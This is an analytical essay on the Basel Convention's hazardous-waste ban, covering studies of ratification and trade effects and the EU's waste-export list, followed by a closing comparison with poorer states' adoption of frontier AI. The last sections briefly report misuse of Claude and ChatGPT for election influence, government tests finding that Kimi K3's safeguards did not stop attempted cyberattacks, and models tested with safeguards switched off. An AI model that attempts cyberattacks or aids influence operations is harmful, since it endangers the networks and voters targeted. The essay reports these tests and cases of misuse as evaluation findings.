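Marcoux and Urpelainen offer the best evidence that poor governments wanted to make these decisions themselves. They argue that activists in rich countries push for treaties on problems in poor ones, such as child labour or toxic dumps, and that poor governments join for reasons of their own. These governments may earn money from the trade and often don't want to end it, but they want help controlling it. The Convention shifts the work of identifying a hazardous cargo from the importer to the exporter, and promises money and technical assistance. It should therefore attract the states with the weakest administrations, while a ban should not.

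To test this, they studied how long countries took to ratify the Convention between 1989 and 2009. Data limits left them with 140 countries, and most of their models leave out members of the OECD and the EU. They used a survival model, a method that medical researchers use to study how long patients live:

rate of ratification at time *t* = *h*₀(*t*) × exp(*β* × bureaucratic quality + *γ* × other factors)

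Here *h*₀(*t*) is the underlying rate of ratification over time. A commercial risk-rating service scores bureaucratic quality from 0 to 4, and the other factors include corruption, democracy, income and population. The main result is the hazard ratio, exp(*β*), the number by which one extra point of quality multiplies a country's rate of ratification. A ratio below 1 means better-run states ratified more slowly.

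| Countries in the model | Hazard ratio | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the OECD and EU (main model) | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| Without the poorest countries | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| Democracies only | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Without landlocked countries | 0.72 | 0.10 |
| With OECD and EU members added | 0.79 | 0.10 |
| Main model with more controls | 0.75 | 0.12 |

In the main model, each extra point of quality cut the rate of ratification by 24 per cent, so the rate at the top of the scale was about a third of the rate at the bottom (0.76⁴). The model predicts that the best-run countries had an even chance of having ratified after eleven years, and the worst-run after about six.

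All six ratios point in the same direction, but they are imprecise. Given the standard error in the main model, the ratio could be anywhere from about 0.59 to 0.98, or from a large effect to almost none. The last two ratios in the table are statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level.

Corruption had the opposite effect, with each extra point cutting the rate of ratification by 31 per cent, perhaps because corrupt governments dislike the openness that a treaty brings. Critics of poor states' consent tend to mention weak capacity and corruption together, but governments with weak capacity joined the consent system faster, while corrupt ones joined more slowly. The two scores are closely correlated and both rest on the rating firm's judgement, so the model may not fully separate their effects.

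When Marcoux and Urpelainen ran the same analysis on the Ban Amendment, they found no relationship between bureaucratic quality and ratification. Their eight country studies are meant to explain why. South Africa and India did not ratify, and officials in both said openly that their countries preferred to keep importing hazardous waste, in India's case partly for shipbreaking. Côte d'Ivoire accepted a large training programme after the *Probo Koala* affair but did not ratify the ban, despite pressure at home and abroad. The Philippines also declined to ratify.

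Three countries ratified for reasons specific to them. Kenya faced a campaign by the Nobel laureate Wangari Maathai, Chile was applying to join the OECD, and Egypt feared an accident in the Suez Canal. According to the eighth study, Australia opposed the global ban but accepted a regional one because it would otherwise probably have to pay for cleaning up its small Pacific neighbours.

The study concluded that developing countries had very little interest in limiting the trade, and it treated the ban's failure to enter into force as part of the evidence. That evidence no longer holds, since the ban came into force in 2019. South Africa and Côte d'Ivoire, which accounted for half of the refusals in the country studies, were among the states whose late ratifications brought it into force. The Basel Action Network's table also lists ratifications by Argentina in September 2011, Antigua and Barbuda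 in 2016 and Algeria in 2017, all after the study's data end.

This does not prove that these governments had come to want a ban, because by then they had little to lose by ratifying. According to Recycling Magazine's *UN receives last ratification from Croatia for Basel Ban Amendment* (2019), the EU had already applied the ban for over 20 years under its own law, so a country that ratified was not giving up European waste it would otherwise have received. Marcoux and Urpelainen themselves accept that governments ratify some treaties for show when they lose nothing by it.

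But if a ratification that takes a government little effort is weak evidence of what it wants, so is a failure to ratify. A busy ministry outside Annex VII could set the amendment aside for twenty years without opposing it. This doesn't affect the estimates for the Convention itself, which show that weak states joined the consent system early. But no global ban was on offer then, so the estimates can't show that those states would have turned one down.

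### Asking for one's own hands to be tied

The obvious reply to the charge of paternalism is that poor countries demanded the ban, through the G77, and won it despite opposition from most rich countries. Sources other than campaigners support this. Marcoux and Urpelainen quote Willy Kempel, an Austrian delegate, who wrote that developing countries had asked for a comprehensive ban "all along", and a legal expert for the Organisation of African Unity, who said that most of its members favoured keeping such waste out of Africa altogether.

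About a hundred countries had already banned hazardous waste imports. For them, the amendment makes exporters help enforce a refusal rather than overriding their choice. The Basel Convention secretariat describes a similar motive, saying that some parties wanted help with wastes they could not manage "but continued to receive".

A government may also want to give up the power to consent because it does not trust its successors. Marcoux and Urpelainen mention a similar argument by Simmons and Danner (2010) about the International Criminal Court, which unstable autocracies may have joined to make their promises credible. A national import ban is a weak promise, because the next cabinet can repeal it and a port official can take a bribe to ignore it. If the exporting state must also forbid the shipment, bribing an official in the importing country is no longer enough to get it through.

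In the earlier example's invented figures, a good shipment gains the country $20 a tonne, a bad one costs it $50, and half the tonnage is bad. An honest and capable office accepts only the good loads and gains $10 for each tonne offered. A corrupt or helpless office accepts everything and loses $15. If a government expects the office to be corrupt or helpless for a share *q* of the coming years, open trade brings in 10 × (1 − *q*) − 15 × *q* on average, which is a loss once *q* passes 40 per cent. A minister who is quite sure of her own judgement could still prefer the ban if she expects the office to be bad that often.

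Many poor states did not bind themselves, since the ban also covers exports to states that never ratified it, such as India. The G77's request for the ban may represent the governments that made it, but it can't count as a promise by those that had doubts, as several did in 1995. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast only until the ship had passed the Sirens, whereas a state not listed in Annex VII has no such release and can't get one by improving its plants or electing a better government.

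### Monaco and Israel ask to join

The UN Environment Programme's *Amendment of the Basel Convention* (1997) contains Monaco's proposal to add itself to Annex VII. A companion paper contains Israel's proposal to add both Israel and Monaco. The parties considered both proposals at their fourth conference, in Kuching, Malaysia, in February 1998.

Campaigners thought that these requests threatened the whole ban. Basel Action Network's *Basel Ban Victory at COP4* (1998) calls the question potentially the most destructive one at the meeting. The network's *BAN Annotated Agenda* (1998) explains that the parties had twice rejected open-ended lists of countries and had chosen a strict line between OECD and non-OECD states as the only enforceable ban.

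The fear was about the countries that might apply after Monaco, which itself hardly mattered. In the earlier example, the trader paid officials $15 a tonne, or $150,000, for their consent to 10,000 tonnes of sludge. If one application opened the country to 500,000 tonnes over the years, the same rate would yield $7.5 million. An opt-out would therefore expose the officials whom the ban is meant to restrain to a larger bribe than before. Neighbouring countries would again face the competition that the ban had ended.

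Monaco and Israel could not add themselves to the annex, however, because the other parties had to agree to any change in it. The conference might have used that power to examine each applicant's plants, and some delegates had a similar compromise in mind. India Environment Portal's *The way of all waste* describes a proposal to develop criteria for membership before the next conference. Several African delegations responded by chanting "No study. No criteria. No additions." Sri Lanka, Cuba and Turkey, an OECD member, supported them. China suggested making no additions until the ban was in force, and many delegations agreed.

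Basel Action Network's *Final Decision on Annex VII* reproduces the decision to leave the annex unchanged until the amendment entered into force. The Convention's technical and legal experts were to explore the issues in the meantime. The document also notes the "deep concern" of Arab and other countries about any change, which may have been as much about Israel as about waste. The amendment entered into force in December 2019, but the annex still has its 1995 wording.

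The annex was an odd measure of competence from the start. India Environment Portal's *At bay or at sea?* (1998) explains that the parties created it essentially to cover European countries outside the OECD. They added Liechtenstein, without inspecting its incinerators, because waste traders could have used its customs union with Switzerland and lack of border controls to get round the ban. Monaco has a similar relationship with France, so by the same reasoning it had a fair claim to be included.

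The Basel parties had declined to add Israel to Annex VII, but Israel joined the OECD in 2010, and Recycling Magazine counts it among the Annex VII countries in 2019. OECD membership put it on the list without any vote under the Convention. It is doubtful whether the OECD examines a country's handling of waste closely before admitting it. Marcoux and Urpelainen report that its "roadmap" for Chile required policies on hazardous waste. But when Mexico was about to join in 1994, an OECD official said that membership would not improve Mexico's environmental regulations, according to a news report that Montgomery cites.

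Montgomery gives other examples of countries that the ban's dividing line classifies badly. Hong Kong had a new, state-of-the-art treatment plant running below capacity, while Greenpeace itself considered Spain, an OECD member, notoriously bad at handling imported hazardous waste. Taiwan and Haiti were on the same side of the line. The line does have real advantages, since a customs officer can apply it in seconds and bribery can't change which side a country is on. But these are reasons for having some fixed line, and a list of inspected plants that experts revised every few years would offer much of the same benefit.

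### The European Union's list

The EU now has a similar system for less dangerous waste. Its Waste Shipment Regulation entered into force on 20 May 2024, and its main export restrictions start to apply between November 2026 and May 2027. According to notes on gov.pl, the Commission has given assurance that the existing ban on sending hazardous waste outside the OECD continues. The other two rows below follow the European Commission's *EU bans plastic waste exports to non-OECD countries* (2026).

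| Waste going from the EU to a non-OECD country | Rule | What the receiving state can do |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | Banned | Nothing |
| Plastic | Banned from 21 November 2026 | Apply to receive it after 21 May 2029 |
| Other non-hazardous | Banned from 21 May 2027 unless the EU has listed the country for that waste | Apply and show that it can manage the waste |

The rule in the last row makes consent necessary but not sufficient, because a government must explicitly request the trade and then show that it can manage the waste soundly. Recycling Today's *European Commission receives applications from non-OECD countries to import nonhazardous recyclables* counted 24 applicants by the February 2025 deadline. The total had reached 32 by 18 September 2026, when the European Commission published *Commission publishes draft list of countries authorised to import EU waste*. The Commission will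 revise the list at least every two years, and states that fail may reapply.

SteelOrbis' *EU publishes draft list of countries authorized to import EU waste*, from a steel-industry news service, reports that the Commission's draft would allow metal waste to go to Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Serbia and Ukraine. For metal, the Commission turned down India, Indonesia, Malaysia, Egypt, Morocco, Pakistan, Thailand, Vietnam and several others, including Taiwan, one of Montgomery's examples of how different non-OECD states can be. India was accepted for some other kinds of waste. Applicants had to show protection equivalent to the EU's own.

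According to SteelOrbis' *EU delays publication of authorized waste export destinations* (2026), the Commission then missed the 21 November legal deadline for adopting the list and said it might adopt it by the end of the year. The start date is still 21 May 2027.

Critics who object to "environmental nannies" have an example in the European Commission, whose officials have assessed the work of 32 governments. Montgomery asked who should decide what is adequate, and here the Commission decides, which he would not have liked. The Commission also has an interest in the outcome. It has said that it may consider further measures on waste exports to secure supplies of recycled materials and keep European industry competitive. Egypt, India and Pakistan together imported more than four million tonnes of European metal scrap in 2025, so refusing them on environmental grounds would also leave more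 scrap for European steelmakers. That doesn't show that the assessments are wrong, but it gives a refused government reason to want a second opinion.

Under this system a refused government can at least argue its case. Morocco told the Commission in November that only five licensed steelworks use its imported iron and steel scrap, that they melt all of it, and that it tracks imports digitally and checks them for radiation. Egypt added authorisation, certification and inspection requirements for scrap imports in October 2026, a few weeks after the draft came out, and sent the Commission further technical documents. Montgomery feared that a ban would make governments neglect their own controls. Egypt improved its controls on paper because doing so might change the Commission's decision, a reason it would not have had for hazardous waste under Article 4A.

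## Has the ban reduced waste shipments to poorer states?

Article 4A's main purpose is to keep rich countries' hazardous waste out of poorer ones. Kellenberg and Levinson tested whether ratifying the ban had that effect in a study published in 2014. They found no sign that the states listed in Annex VII slowed their waste exports to unlisted states after ratifying. But several limits in their data could have hidden a real effect.

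### A third less waste, then none

States report their waste shipments under the Convention only after joining it, so those records can't be used to compare shipments before and after. Kellenberg and Levinson instead used customs records from the United Nations' Comtrade database, which sorts traded goods by six-digit codes. They picked 60 codes whose descriptions were mainly "waste", "scrap", "slag", "residue" or "ash", ranging from clinical waste and dead batteries to sawdust and cotton yarn. For each year from 1988 to 2008, they added up the tons that each of 124 countries sent to each of the others. After they left out pairs with no trade or no figures for national income, 46,149 yearly flows remained.

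The raw totals don't suggest that the ban reduced shipments. Trade in these wastes grew from 45 million tons in 1992 to 221 million in 2008, and shipments from listed to unlisted states made up more than a quarter of the growth since 1988. After a listed state ratified, its average yearly shipment to an unlisted partner doubled from about 17,000 to 34,000 tons. But nearly every state's waste trade was growing, and a state whose imports were rising may have ratified for that reason. Measuring the ban's effect therefore requires estimating how much waste would have moved if no state had ratified.

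To estimate this, Kellenberg and Levinson used a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from the size of their economies and the distance between them. In simplified form:

ln(tons from *i* to *j* in year *t*) = *a* × ln(GDP of *i*) + *b* × ln(GDP of *j*) − *c* × ln(distance) + *d* × ban + other factors

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and "ban" is 1 if *i* is a listed state that has ratified and *j* is unlisted, and 0 otherwise. The other factors include shared borders and languages, colonial ties, trade agreements and each country's treaty status. The model fits trade in waste about as well as it fits trade in ordinary goods. For example, doubling the distance between two countries halves the waste they trade.

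In the simplest version, *d* was −0.401, meaning that the shipments the ban forbids were about 33 per cent smaller than the model would otherwise predict. The ban may not have caused this difference, because the states that ratified it may always have sent less waste to poorer states. Suppose that two listed states each export 100,000 tons of waste a year. One ratified in 2002 and has always sent 20,000 tons to poorer states, while the other never ratified and has always sent 30,000. Comparing the two makes ratification appear to have cut these shipments by a third, although neither state changed what it did.

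Economists deal with this by adding fixed effects, a separate constant for each factor they want to control for. Kellenberg and Levinson gave every country its own constant for every year, which removes anything that affected all of Germany's waste exports in 2003, such as a recession or a landfill tax. It doesn't remove a country's lasting tendency to send little waste to poor states, and the estimate stayed at about a third. They then added a constant for every pair of countries, so that Germany's shipments to India were compared with its earlier shipments to India, and the effect disappeared.

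The table gives their estimates of *d*, with standard errors in brackets. The right-hand column shows the same test on 20 codes that closely match the Convention's list of hazardous wastes, such as lead scrap and battery waste.

| What the model holds constant | All 60 codes | 20 most hazardous codes |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide changes from year to year | −0.401 (0.080) | −0.899 (0.156) |
| Each country in each year | −0.409 (0.079) | −0.433 (0.149) |
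| Each country in each year, and each pair of countries | 0.022 (0.081) | −0.123 (0.142) |

Neither estimate in the bottom row is statistically different from zero, but both are too imprecise to show that there was no effect. The standard error for all 60 codes is consistent with anything from a 13 per cent fall to a 20 per cent rise, and a fall of a third is possible for the 20 most hazardous codes.

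Waste might also have reached poorer states indirectly, for example from Germany to India through the United States. Kellenberg and Levinson looked for such rerouting and did not find it. Ratifying states sent a larger share of their waste to listed states that had not ratified, but they had done so before the ban existed, and the share was falling. The non-ratifiers that took most of their waste from ratifying states did not pass a larger share on to poorer countries either.

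### Where ratification did go with less waste

In the strictest model, one group of shipments fell after an unlisted state ratified the ban. Its imports of the 20 most hazardous categories of waste from listed states were about 44 per cent lower.

The amendment gives an unlisted state no new duties, so ratification alone cannot have caused this fall. The more likely cause is that governments which ratified had also decided to keep such waste out, by law or by refusing consent. Kellenberg and Levinson interpret the result similarly, as poorer states protecting their own environment, and note that it is not obvious why they needed a treaty to do so. If exporting and importing states had been enforcing the ban together, imports should have fallen most where both had ratified, but they did not.

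The result may also be due to chance. It is one of eight estimates of the ban's effects in the strictest models, four for each list of codes. If the ban had no effect and the eight tests were independent, at least one would be statistically significant about a third of the time.

If the fall in shipments is real, it supports import bans better than it supports Article 4A's export ban, because shipments fell only where the importing country's government had itself declared against them.

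### What customs codes miss

Customs officers classify goods by what they are, while the Convention classifies waste by the harm it can do to people. Customs officers record a crushed car as ferrous scrap whether or not someone has drained the oil and antifreeze, but the Convention may treat it as hazardous if those fluids remain. Kellenberg and Levinson found correlations of 0.51 and 0.37 between their two lists and the official reports of hazardous waste, where 1 would be a perfect match. If a tenth of the tonnage under the 60 codes was hazardous and the ban stopped all of it, the total would fall by 10 per cent, too little for the model to distinguish from no change. The shorter list is also flawed because it includes municipal waste and the ash from burning it, which the ban does not cover.

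The model also leaves out any year in which one country sent another no waste, because zero has no logarithm. If ratification ended the trade between two countries altogether, their later years would drop out of the data instead of counting in the ban's favour.

A further problem is that the study's data end in 2008 and the ban came into force in December 2019, so Kellenberg and Levinson could test only early ratification and the national laws that usually came with it. In Europe the law came well before many countries ratified. The Council of the EU, in the text of the new Waste Shipment Regulation, dates the Union's implementation of the ban to 1997, but Italy, for instance, ratified only in 2009. If the study dated the ban by each country's ratification, it treated Italy as having no ban in any year, although European law already bound Italian exporters. It would then have counted any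 fall in shipments caused by the European law as happening without the ban.

The same difficulty affects a study of hazardous waste alone. In *Waste haven effect*, Nuñez-Rocha (2016) combined customs data with the Convention's records for 2003 to 2010 and compared EU exports before and after 2007, when an EU regulation that carried the ban took effect. She found no evidence that the regulation had reduced exports to developing countries in Africa, Asia or the Americas. But if the EU had applied the ban since 1997, it was already law throughout the period she studied, so a null result would be expected.

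It is more surprising that she found any trade at all, because lawful exports of hazardous waste from the EU to developing countries in Asia should have been close to nil. Average shipments on that route, under codes chosen to capture hazardous waste, were about three quarters higher after 2007 than before, though the change was not statistically significant when compared with Asia's imports from other OECD countries. The records must therefore include harmless material that shares a code with hazardous waste, mistakes, or illegal shipments declared under the correct code.

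### The Convention as a trade club

In the strictest model for the 20 most hazardous codes, Kellenberg and Levinson also found that two countries traded about 48 per cent more waste once both had joined the Basel Convention itself. One reason may be that the Convention bars trade between parties and non-parties, so two countries cannot trade waste when only one has joined but can resume once the other joins.

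Economists call such an arrangement a trade club. Deltas and Thakur (2023), in *Trade Clubs and International Environmental Agreements*, estimated how joining this club affected a country's waste trade, depending on how many other countries had already joined. They used data for 1988 to 2019 and a method that includes observations of zero trade. The table gives the estimated change in the value of the joining country's trade.

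| Share of states in the Convention | Trade with a non-member | Trade with a member | Waste trade overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −62% | −23% | −42% |
| 60% | −63% | −2% | −26% |
| 70% | −62% | +30% | +2% |
| 80% | −59% | +83% | +54% |
| 90% | −52% | +182% | +159% |

Countries that joined early lost access to most of their possible trading partners, while those that joined late gained access to nearly all of them. Countries that stayed out had almost no partners left. These figures come from conference slides on unfinished work, and each is an average over nine versions of the model. The largest are based on years when few countries remained outside, so they are probably the least reliable. Still, the figures are consistent with the 48 per cent, and they suggest that the consent system mostly shifted the waste trade towards members and did little to reduce it.

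The Ban Amendment gives listed states no trade incentive to ratify. One that ratifies gives up customers in unlisted states and gains none, while one that stays out, like Japan, loses no trading partners and faces less competition. This may partly explain why seven OECD members still have not ratified.

### Official figures, before and after 2019

Yang (2020), in *Trade for the Environment*, analysed governments' reports to the Convention's secretariat, which use the Convention's definition of hazardous waste. Yang found that about 87 per cent of the trade reported for 1998 to 2011 was between industrialised countries. Before the ban, Montgomery had estimated that 80 to 90 per cent or more of rich countries' exports went to OECD countries. The pattern therefore seems to have changed little, though the two figures measure slightly different things.

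Over the same years, industrialised countries' imports of hazardous waste quadrupled, from 2.95 to 11.8 million tonnes. Yang thinks that the EU's common market and its adoption of the ban encouraged member states to specialise in treating particular wastes. If some of that waste would otherwise have gone to Africa or Asia, the ban worked. The totals don't show whether this happened, because they would also have risen if European firms had simply found it easier to send waste to one another.

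The reports are weakest on the shipments the ban targets. The United States files none because it is not a party. India and China often report how much hazardous waste they generate but not how much they trade, and most of the least developed countries cannot inspect what crosses their borders. Even in Europe, the figures differ. Yang counts 25.8 million tonnes of hazardous waste traded between EU countries in 2016, while Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, counts 7.8 million tonnes exported by 27 member states in 2018, including shipments to one another. One reason may be that Yang includes fuel made from refuse, which accounted for about 80 per cent of British exports.

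The entry into force in 2019 is a poor test of whether the ban reduced shipments, because it changed little for European exporters and nothing for exporters in listed states that have not ratified the amendment. A sudden drop in shipments in 2020 would therefore have been surprising, even if the ban had worked very well in the 1990s.

Newer trade data mostly concern other kinds of waste. Recycling Magazine's *EU exported 32 million tonnes of waste in 2022* lists 3.5 million tonnes going to India, 1.6 million to Egypt, 1.2 million to Pakistan and 1.1 million to Indonesia. These four countries received almost a quarter of the total, but the figures cover every kind of waste, and most of it may be ordinary scrap that exporters could lawfully send. *Not All Waste Trades Alike* (Bolatto, Santi and Tremuli, 2026) also uses a gravity model, but for plastics, paper, glass, steel and aluminium.

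The trade in plastic waste offers the closest thing to a test of what new restrictions can do. In 2021 the Convention's parties brought most mixed plastic waste under the consent procedure, and the EU partly banned its export to countries outside the OECD. *Shift to intra-EU-OECD trade enhanced environmental benefits after Basel Convention Plastic Waste* compares trade among 21 countries in 2019–2020 with trade in 2021–2022. The share moving among the EU and OECD countries in the sample rose by 12 percentage points, to 71 per cent. This suggests that trade can shift quickly when the rules change on a known date, but a comparison of two short periods cannot separate the effect of the new rules from that of the pandemic or of China's 2018 import ban, which had already disrupted the market.

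### Waste that nobody declares

None of these figures covers waste that traders hide. CSIS's *The Basel Convention*, a 2021 briefing from a Washington think tank, describes traders labelling shipments as recyclable or mixing hazardous waste into loads of real recyclables. Customs data list a load that passes as a product or clean scrap under that false description, if they list it at all. So if the ban pushed some traders from lawful exports into smuggling, Kellenberg and Levinson's model would have counted the shift as a reduction in waste exports.

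Campaigners believe the hidden trade is large. Puckett told American Recycler in 2019 that many countries received "hundreds of containers" of unwanted electronic and household waste every day. He gave no method, and it is unclear whether he meant each country or all of them together. If he meant a total of 300 containers a day, and each held 20 tonnes, the trade would be about 2.2 million tonnes a year, nearly a fifth of what industrialised countries reported importing in 2011. That would be enough to matter, but both the number of containers and their weight are guesses.

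Seizures are better documented, but they depend as much on the share of containers a port inspects as on how much illegal waste arrives. Suppose two ports choose containers to inspect at random. Port A opens one in 100 and finds 20 illegal loads, while Port B opens one in 10 and finds 100. Port B reports five times as many seizures, but about 2,000 illegal loads are arriving at Port A and only about 1,000 at Port B.

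The ban makes some shipments illegal even when the importing government has approved them. If it cut these shipments from 100 a year to 50 and customs officers caught five, seizures would rise from zero to five even though the trade had halved. A rise in seizures therefore does not show whether the ban is working.

### Blame without less trade

Kellenberg and Levinson think the ban barely changed the amount of waste shipped, because ratifying states were only confirming what was happening anyway. This is plausible, since more than a hundred countries had their own import bans by 1995. If they are right, the ban protected few people, but it also cost recyclers little and overrode few governments' wishes.

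The ban could still change who is to blame for harm. Under the 1989 rules, an exporter accused of poisoning a village can produce the importing state's written consent, and the accuser then has to show that someone obtained it by fraud or that the exporting state had reason to expect bad management. Under the ban, that consent is no defence, and a prosecutor in an exporting state that has accepted the amendment needs to show only that the waste was hazardous and that its destination was not on the list of permitted countries. Fieldfisher, a law firm, describes any shipment that breaks the Convention as illegal and a criminal act. Blame also affects who has to clean up, because Article 9 makes the exporting state take illegal waste back if the exporter was at fault, but makes the importing state deal with it if the importer was.

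The *Probo Koala* case shows that a rule can have some use even when it fails to stop a shipment, because a Dutch court later fined Trafigura for offences connected with the export. But the €1 million fine was a weak deterrent. It was about three times the disposal bill that the company had refused in Amsterdam, so a firm that feared only the fine would have saved money by dumping if it thought its chance of being caught was below about one in three.

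Importing states can sometimes send waste back without the ban. According to CSIS, Indonesia has returned nearly 250 containers to the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Australia. The American and Australian returns cannot have relied on the amendment, because neither country has accepted it. They depended on Indonesian officials opening the containers. When nobody opens them, an exporter can break the law undetected, and the people living beside the waste still have to find someone to sue.

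## How do poorer states come to accept frontier AI, and can they judge it?

Hazardous waste has to be shipped across a border, and the 1989 Basel Convention requires an official of the importing state to consent in writing. Frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, mostly runs on servers abroad and reaches people over the internet. Poorer states come to accept it in three ways. A government may sign an agreement with the company that makes a model, or a public body may pay for a service that uses one. Often, residents open accounts themselves without any official decision.

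Poorer states nearly always get frontier AI from foreign suppliers. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, a preprint on export controls, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) write that a few firms in the United States and China make the most capable models.

### Agreements with the companies

On 17 February 2026, Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, announced a three-year memorandum of understanding with Rwanda (Anthropic, 2026). Programmers in government institutions get Claude and the coding tool Claude Code, along with training and API credits for building the model into other software. The memorandum also includes an education deal from the previous autumn, which covers 2,000 Claude Pro licences for educators, AI training for civil servants and a study aid for eight African countries. In health, Anthropic promised to support the government's plans to eliminate cervical cancer and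 reduce malaria and maternal deaths, but it did not describe any particular system.

Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation was vaguer in its own announcement, *Government of Rwanda and Anthropic strengthen partnership to advance AI*, which mentions "access to AI tools for educators" but not the number of licences. Neither side stated a price, included the text of the memorandum or named anyone who had assessed the risks. Rwanda may well pay nothing, since the credits and training look like gifts. But credits run out, and neither announcement covers what the government would pay afterwards.

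El Salvador agreed to a much larger project. In December 2025 xAI (2025), Elon Musk's AI company, announced that it would put its Grok chatbot into more than 5,000 public schools over two years, to tutor over a million pupils at their own pace. President Nayib Bukele described his country as a "testbed for innovation". Infobae's *Estudiantes del sector público salvadoreño tendrán tutor gratuito con IA* (2026) reports that pupils will not pay for the tutor. The state may still have to pay, and xAI gave no price. The company also did not explain the technical details, as The Tico Times' *Bukele and Elon Musk Bring Grok AI to El Salvador Public Schools* (2025) pointed out.

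xAI expects the project to produce new "methodologies, datasets, and frameworks" for the responsible use of AI in classrooms. The rules for using the tutor are therefore partly an output of the project, and children may be using it before anyone has finished writing them. Infobae, relying on a trade publication, reports that the plan includes periodic audits and controls on pupils' data, but it does not name an auditor. xAI did not say who will own the datasets.

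It is also unclear how widely Salvadoran schools use Grok. Canal 12's *Banco Mundial destaca la inteligencia artificial en la educación* reports digital tutors in about 1,000 schools, but that programme started with ten schools in 2024, before the xAI deal. Estrategia & Negocios' *El Salvador lleva la IA a 1.000 escuelas para transformar el aprendizaje* (2026) describes the programme as part of a reform supported by the World Bank and aimed at about 500,000 pupils. San Marino RTV's *AI a scuola* identifies the tutor in a 171-school pilot as Grok and puts the World Bank's funding at about $500 million. If these are the same programme, at least the earliest tutors probably weren't Grok.

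The government says that pupils in the 171 schools who used the assistants scored above the national average in reading, mathematics and science. This is weak evidence for whichever tutor they used, because teacher attendance also rose from 76 to 97 per cent during the trial, and pupils learn more when their teachers turn up. The schools may also have been above average to begin with. Bukele called the pilot a proof of concept and said the hard part was still to come. The government plans to judge the full programme by the international PISA tests, whose results it expects in 2029, more than a year after xAI's two-year rollout is due to finish.

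Kenya's agreement is the most recent and commits the parties to the least. Kenya and Anthropic signed a joint declaration in New York on 22 September 2026, covering skills, research, public services, education, health, and the safety and evaluation of AI. According to Pulse Kenya's *Kenya signs AI deal with Anthropic* (2026), Kenyan law, including its rules on data protection and cybersecurity, will govern any later programme that involves access, and the state keeps its authority over public data. Whitehead (2026), in *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic*, reports that the parties announced no funding, tools or timetable, so there is not yet much to assess.

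| Agreement | What the company offered | Price announced | Who assessed the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Salvador and xAI, December 2025 | Grok as a tutor for over a million pupils | None, though free to pupils | Nobody named; audits reportedly planned |
| Rwanda and Anthropic, February 2026 | Claude for state programmers, credits, 2,000 licences, training | None | Nobody named |
| Kenya and Anthropic, September 2026 | Cooperation, with pilots to follow | None | Nobody named; Kenyan law will apply to later programmes |

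Kenya's is the only one of the three that covers the government's own ability to evaluate AI. Philip Thigo, the Kenyan envoy who opened the talks in June, said in Radio Generation's *Kenya, Anthropic deepen responsible AI collaboration* (2026) that it would make the country better able to take part in evaluating and governing these technologies. The request is sensible, but Anthropic would be helping to train the people who may have to judge its products, so Kenya would also want training from another source.

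For Rwanda and El Salvador, the undisclosed terms matter more than the missing prices. In their announcements, the companies do not explain what they may do with the data that schools and ministries feed into their models, who is liable if a tool gives harmful advice, or whether the government may see safety test results. A journalist in El Salvador would struggle to find out. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, quotes a Salvadoran reporter who used official statistics to map teenage pregnancies in 2018 as saying that the health ministry no longer gives out such basic information.

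### Public services that run on a bought model

El Salvador also shows how a government can pay for AI without negotiating over the model. Global Voices' *AI hype narrative reaches the public healthcare system in El Salvador* (2026) describes DoctorSV, a telemedicine app that the government launched in 2025 with support from Google and CAF, a Latin American development bank. In the second phase, announced in April 2026, an AI assistant checks patients' questionnaire answers and medical records for signs of chronic disease. It orders laboratory tests without an appointment and gives the doctor a provisional classification when the results arrive. It then sends messages and schedules calls to help patients keep up their treatment.

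Here at least one kind of cost is known, because the money comes from a loan that Salvadorans will have to repay. Iván Solano, who heads the country's Medical College, objected to the loan and to the app getting preference in budget and supplies while hospitals run short. He did not object to the app itself, and accepted that it might be an immediate solution for some patients. The secretary of a doctors' union was harsher and said that El Salvador had again become a "testing lab", as it had with bitcoin. Cybersecurity experts warned that there was too little information to tell whether the app would protect medical records. They had recent reason to worry, since hackers got into several state institutions in 2024.

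These critics were doctors and security specialists who understood the risks well enough to argue about them in public, so El Salvador does have people who can judge such a system. They seem to lack the documents and any formal part in the decision. The state is less neutral, since its law to promote AI is meant both to attract the industry and to keep it in check. The law's aims include a favourable environment for AI, with adequate protections for companies in the sector, as well as accountability and dealing with bias and misuse (Government of El Salvador, 2025).

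Sometimes a donor pays instead. In January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI launched Horizon1000, a plan to equip 1,000 primary health clinics in sub-Saharan Africa with AI tools by 2028, starting in Rwanda (Fortune, 2026). The tools are meant to help staff with patient intake, triage, referrals and medical information in local languages, according to GeekWire. Together the two organisations committed up to $50 million in money, technology and technical support. That is at most $50,000 a clinic, and the value of the technology share depends on how OpenAI prices it.

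The Gates Foundation and OpenAI launched a $50M AI health programme in Africa about a year after the Trump administration shut down USAID, the American government's aid agency (Adegoke, 2026). A health ministry that had lost American aid would be comparing AI in its clinics with what its smaller budget could provide, not with the nurses and medicines it used to have.

### Use that no official approved

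Most people who use a chatbot do not ask a ministry for permission. Whitehead mentions Google's free AI subscriptions in 27 African countries, and users need only an account to get one. He also reports that, days before the signing in New York, Anthropic had described a Kenyan user's misuse of Claude in a threat report. So people in Kenya were already using Claude before their government had agreed to anything.

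*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers and practitioners from Africa, describes a similar case in Ghana, where a self-described youth organisation used ChatGPT to write comments and articles meant to influence the presidential election. OpenAI found the accounts and banned them. A government would have needed the company's records to do the same.

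Companies that make open-weight models publish the trained model itself, so anyone with enough computing power can run a copy, and not even the company can intervene. The Chinese firm Moonshot AI announced such a model, Kimi K3, on 16 July 2026. British and American government testers found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. A poorer state cannot refuse a model that its residents can download, though few residents could afford the machines to run one that large.

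### Testing a model

That test of Kimi K3 illustrates what it takes to judge a frontier model. The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart published their assessment a week after the announcement. As Woodward and Rogoyski summarise it, the testers gave the model 41 recent flaws in V8, a piece of web software, and measured how far it could turn them into working attacks. They also ran it through a 32-step exercise on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about twenty hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models. To measure the American models' ability fairly, the testers ran them with safeguards switched off, which presumably needed the developers' help.

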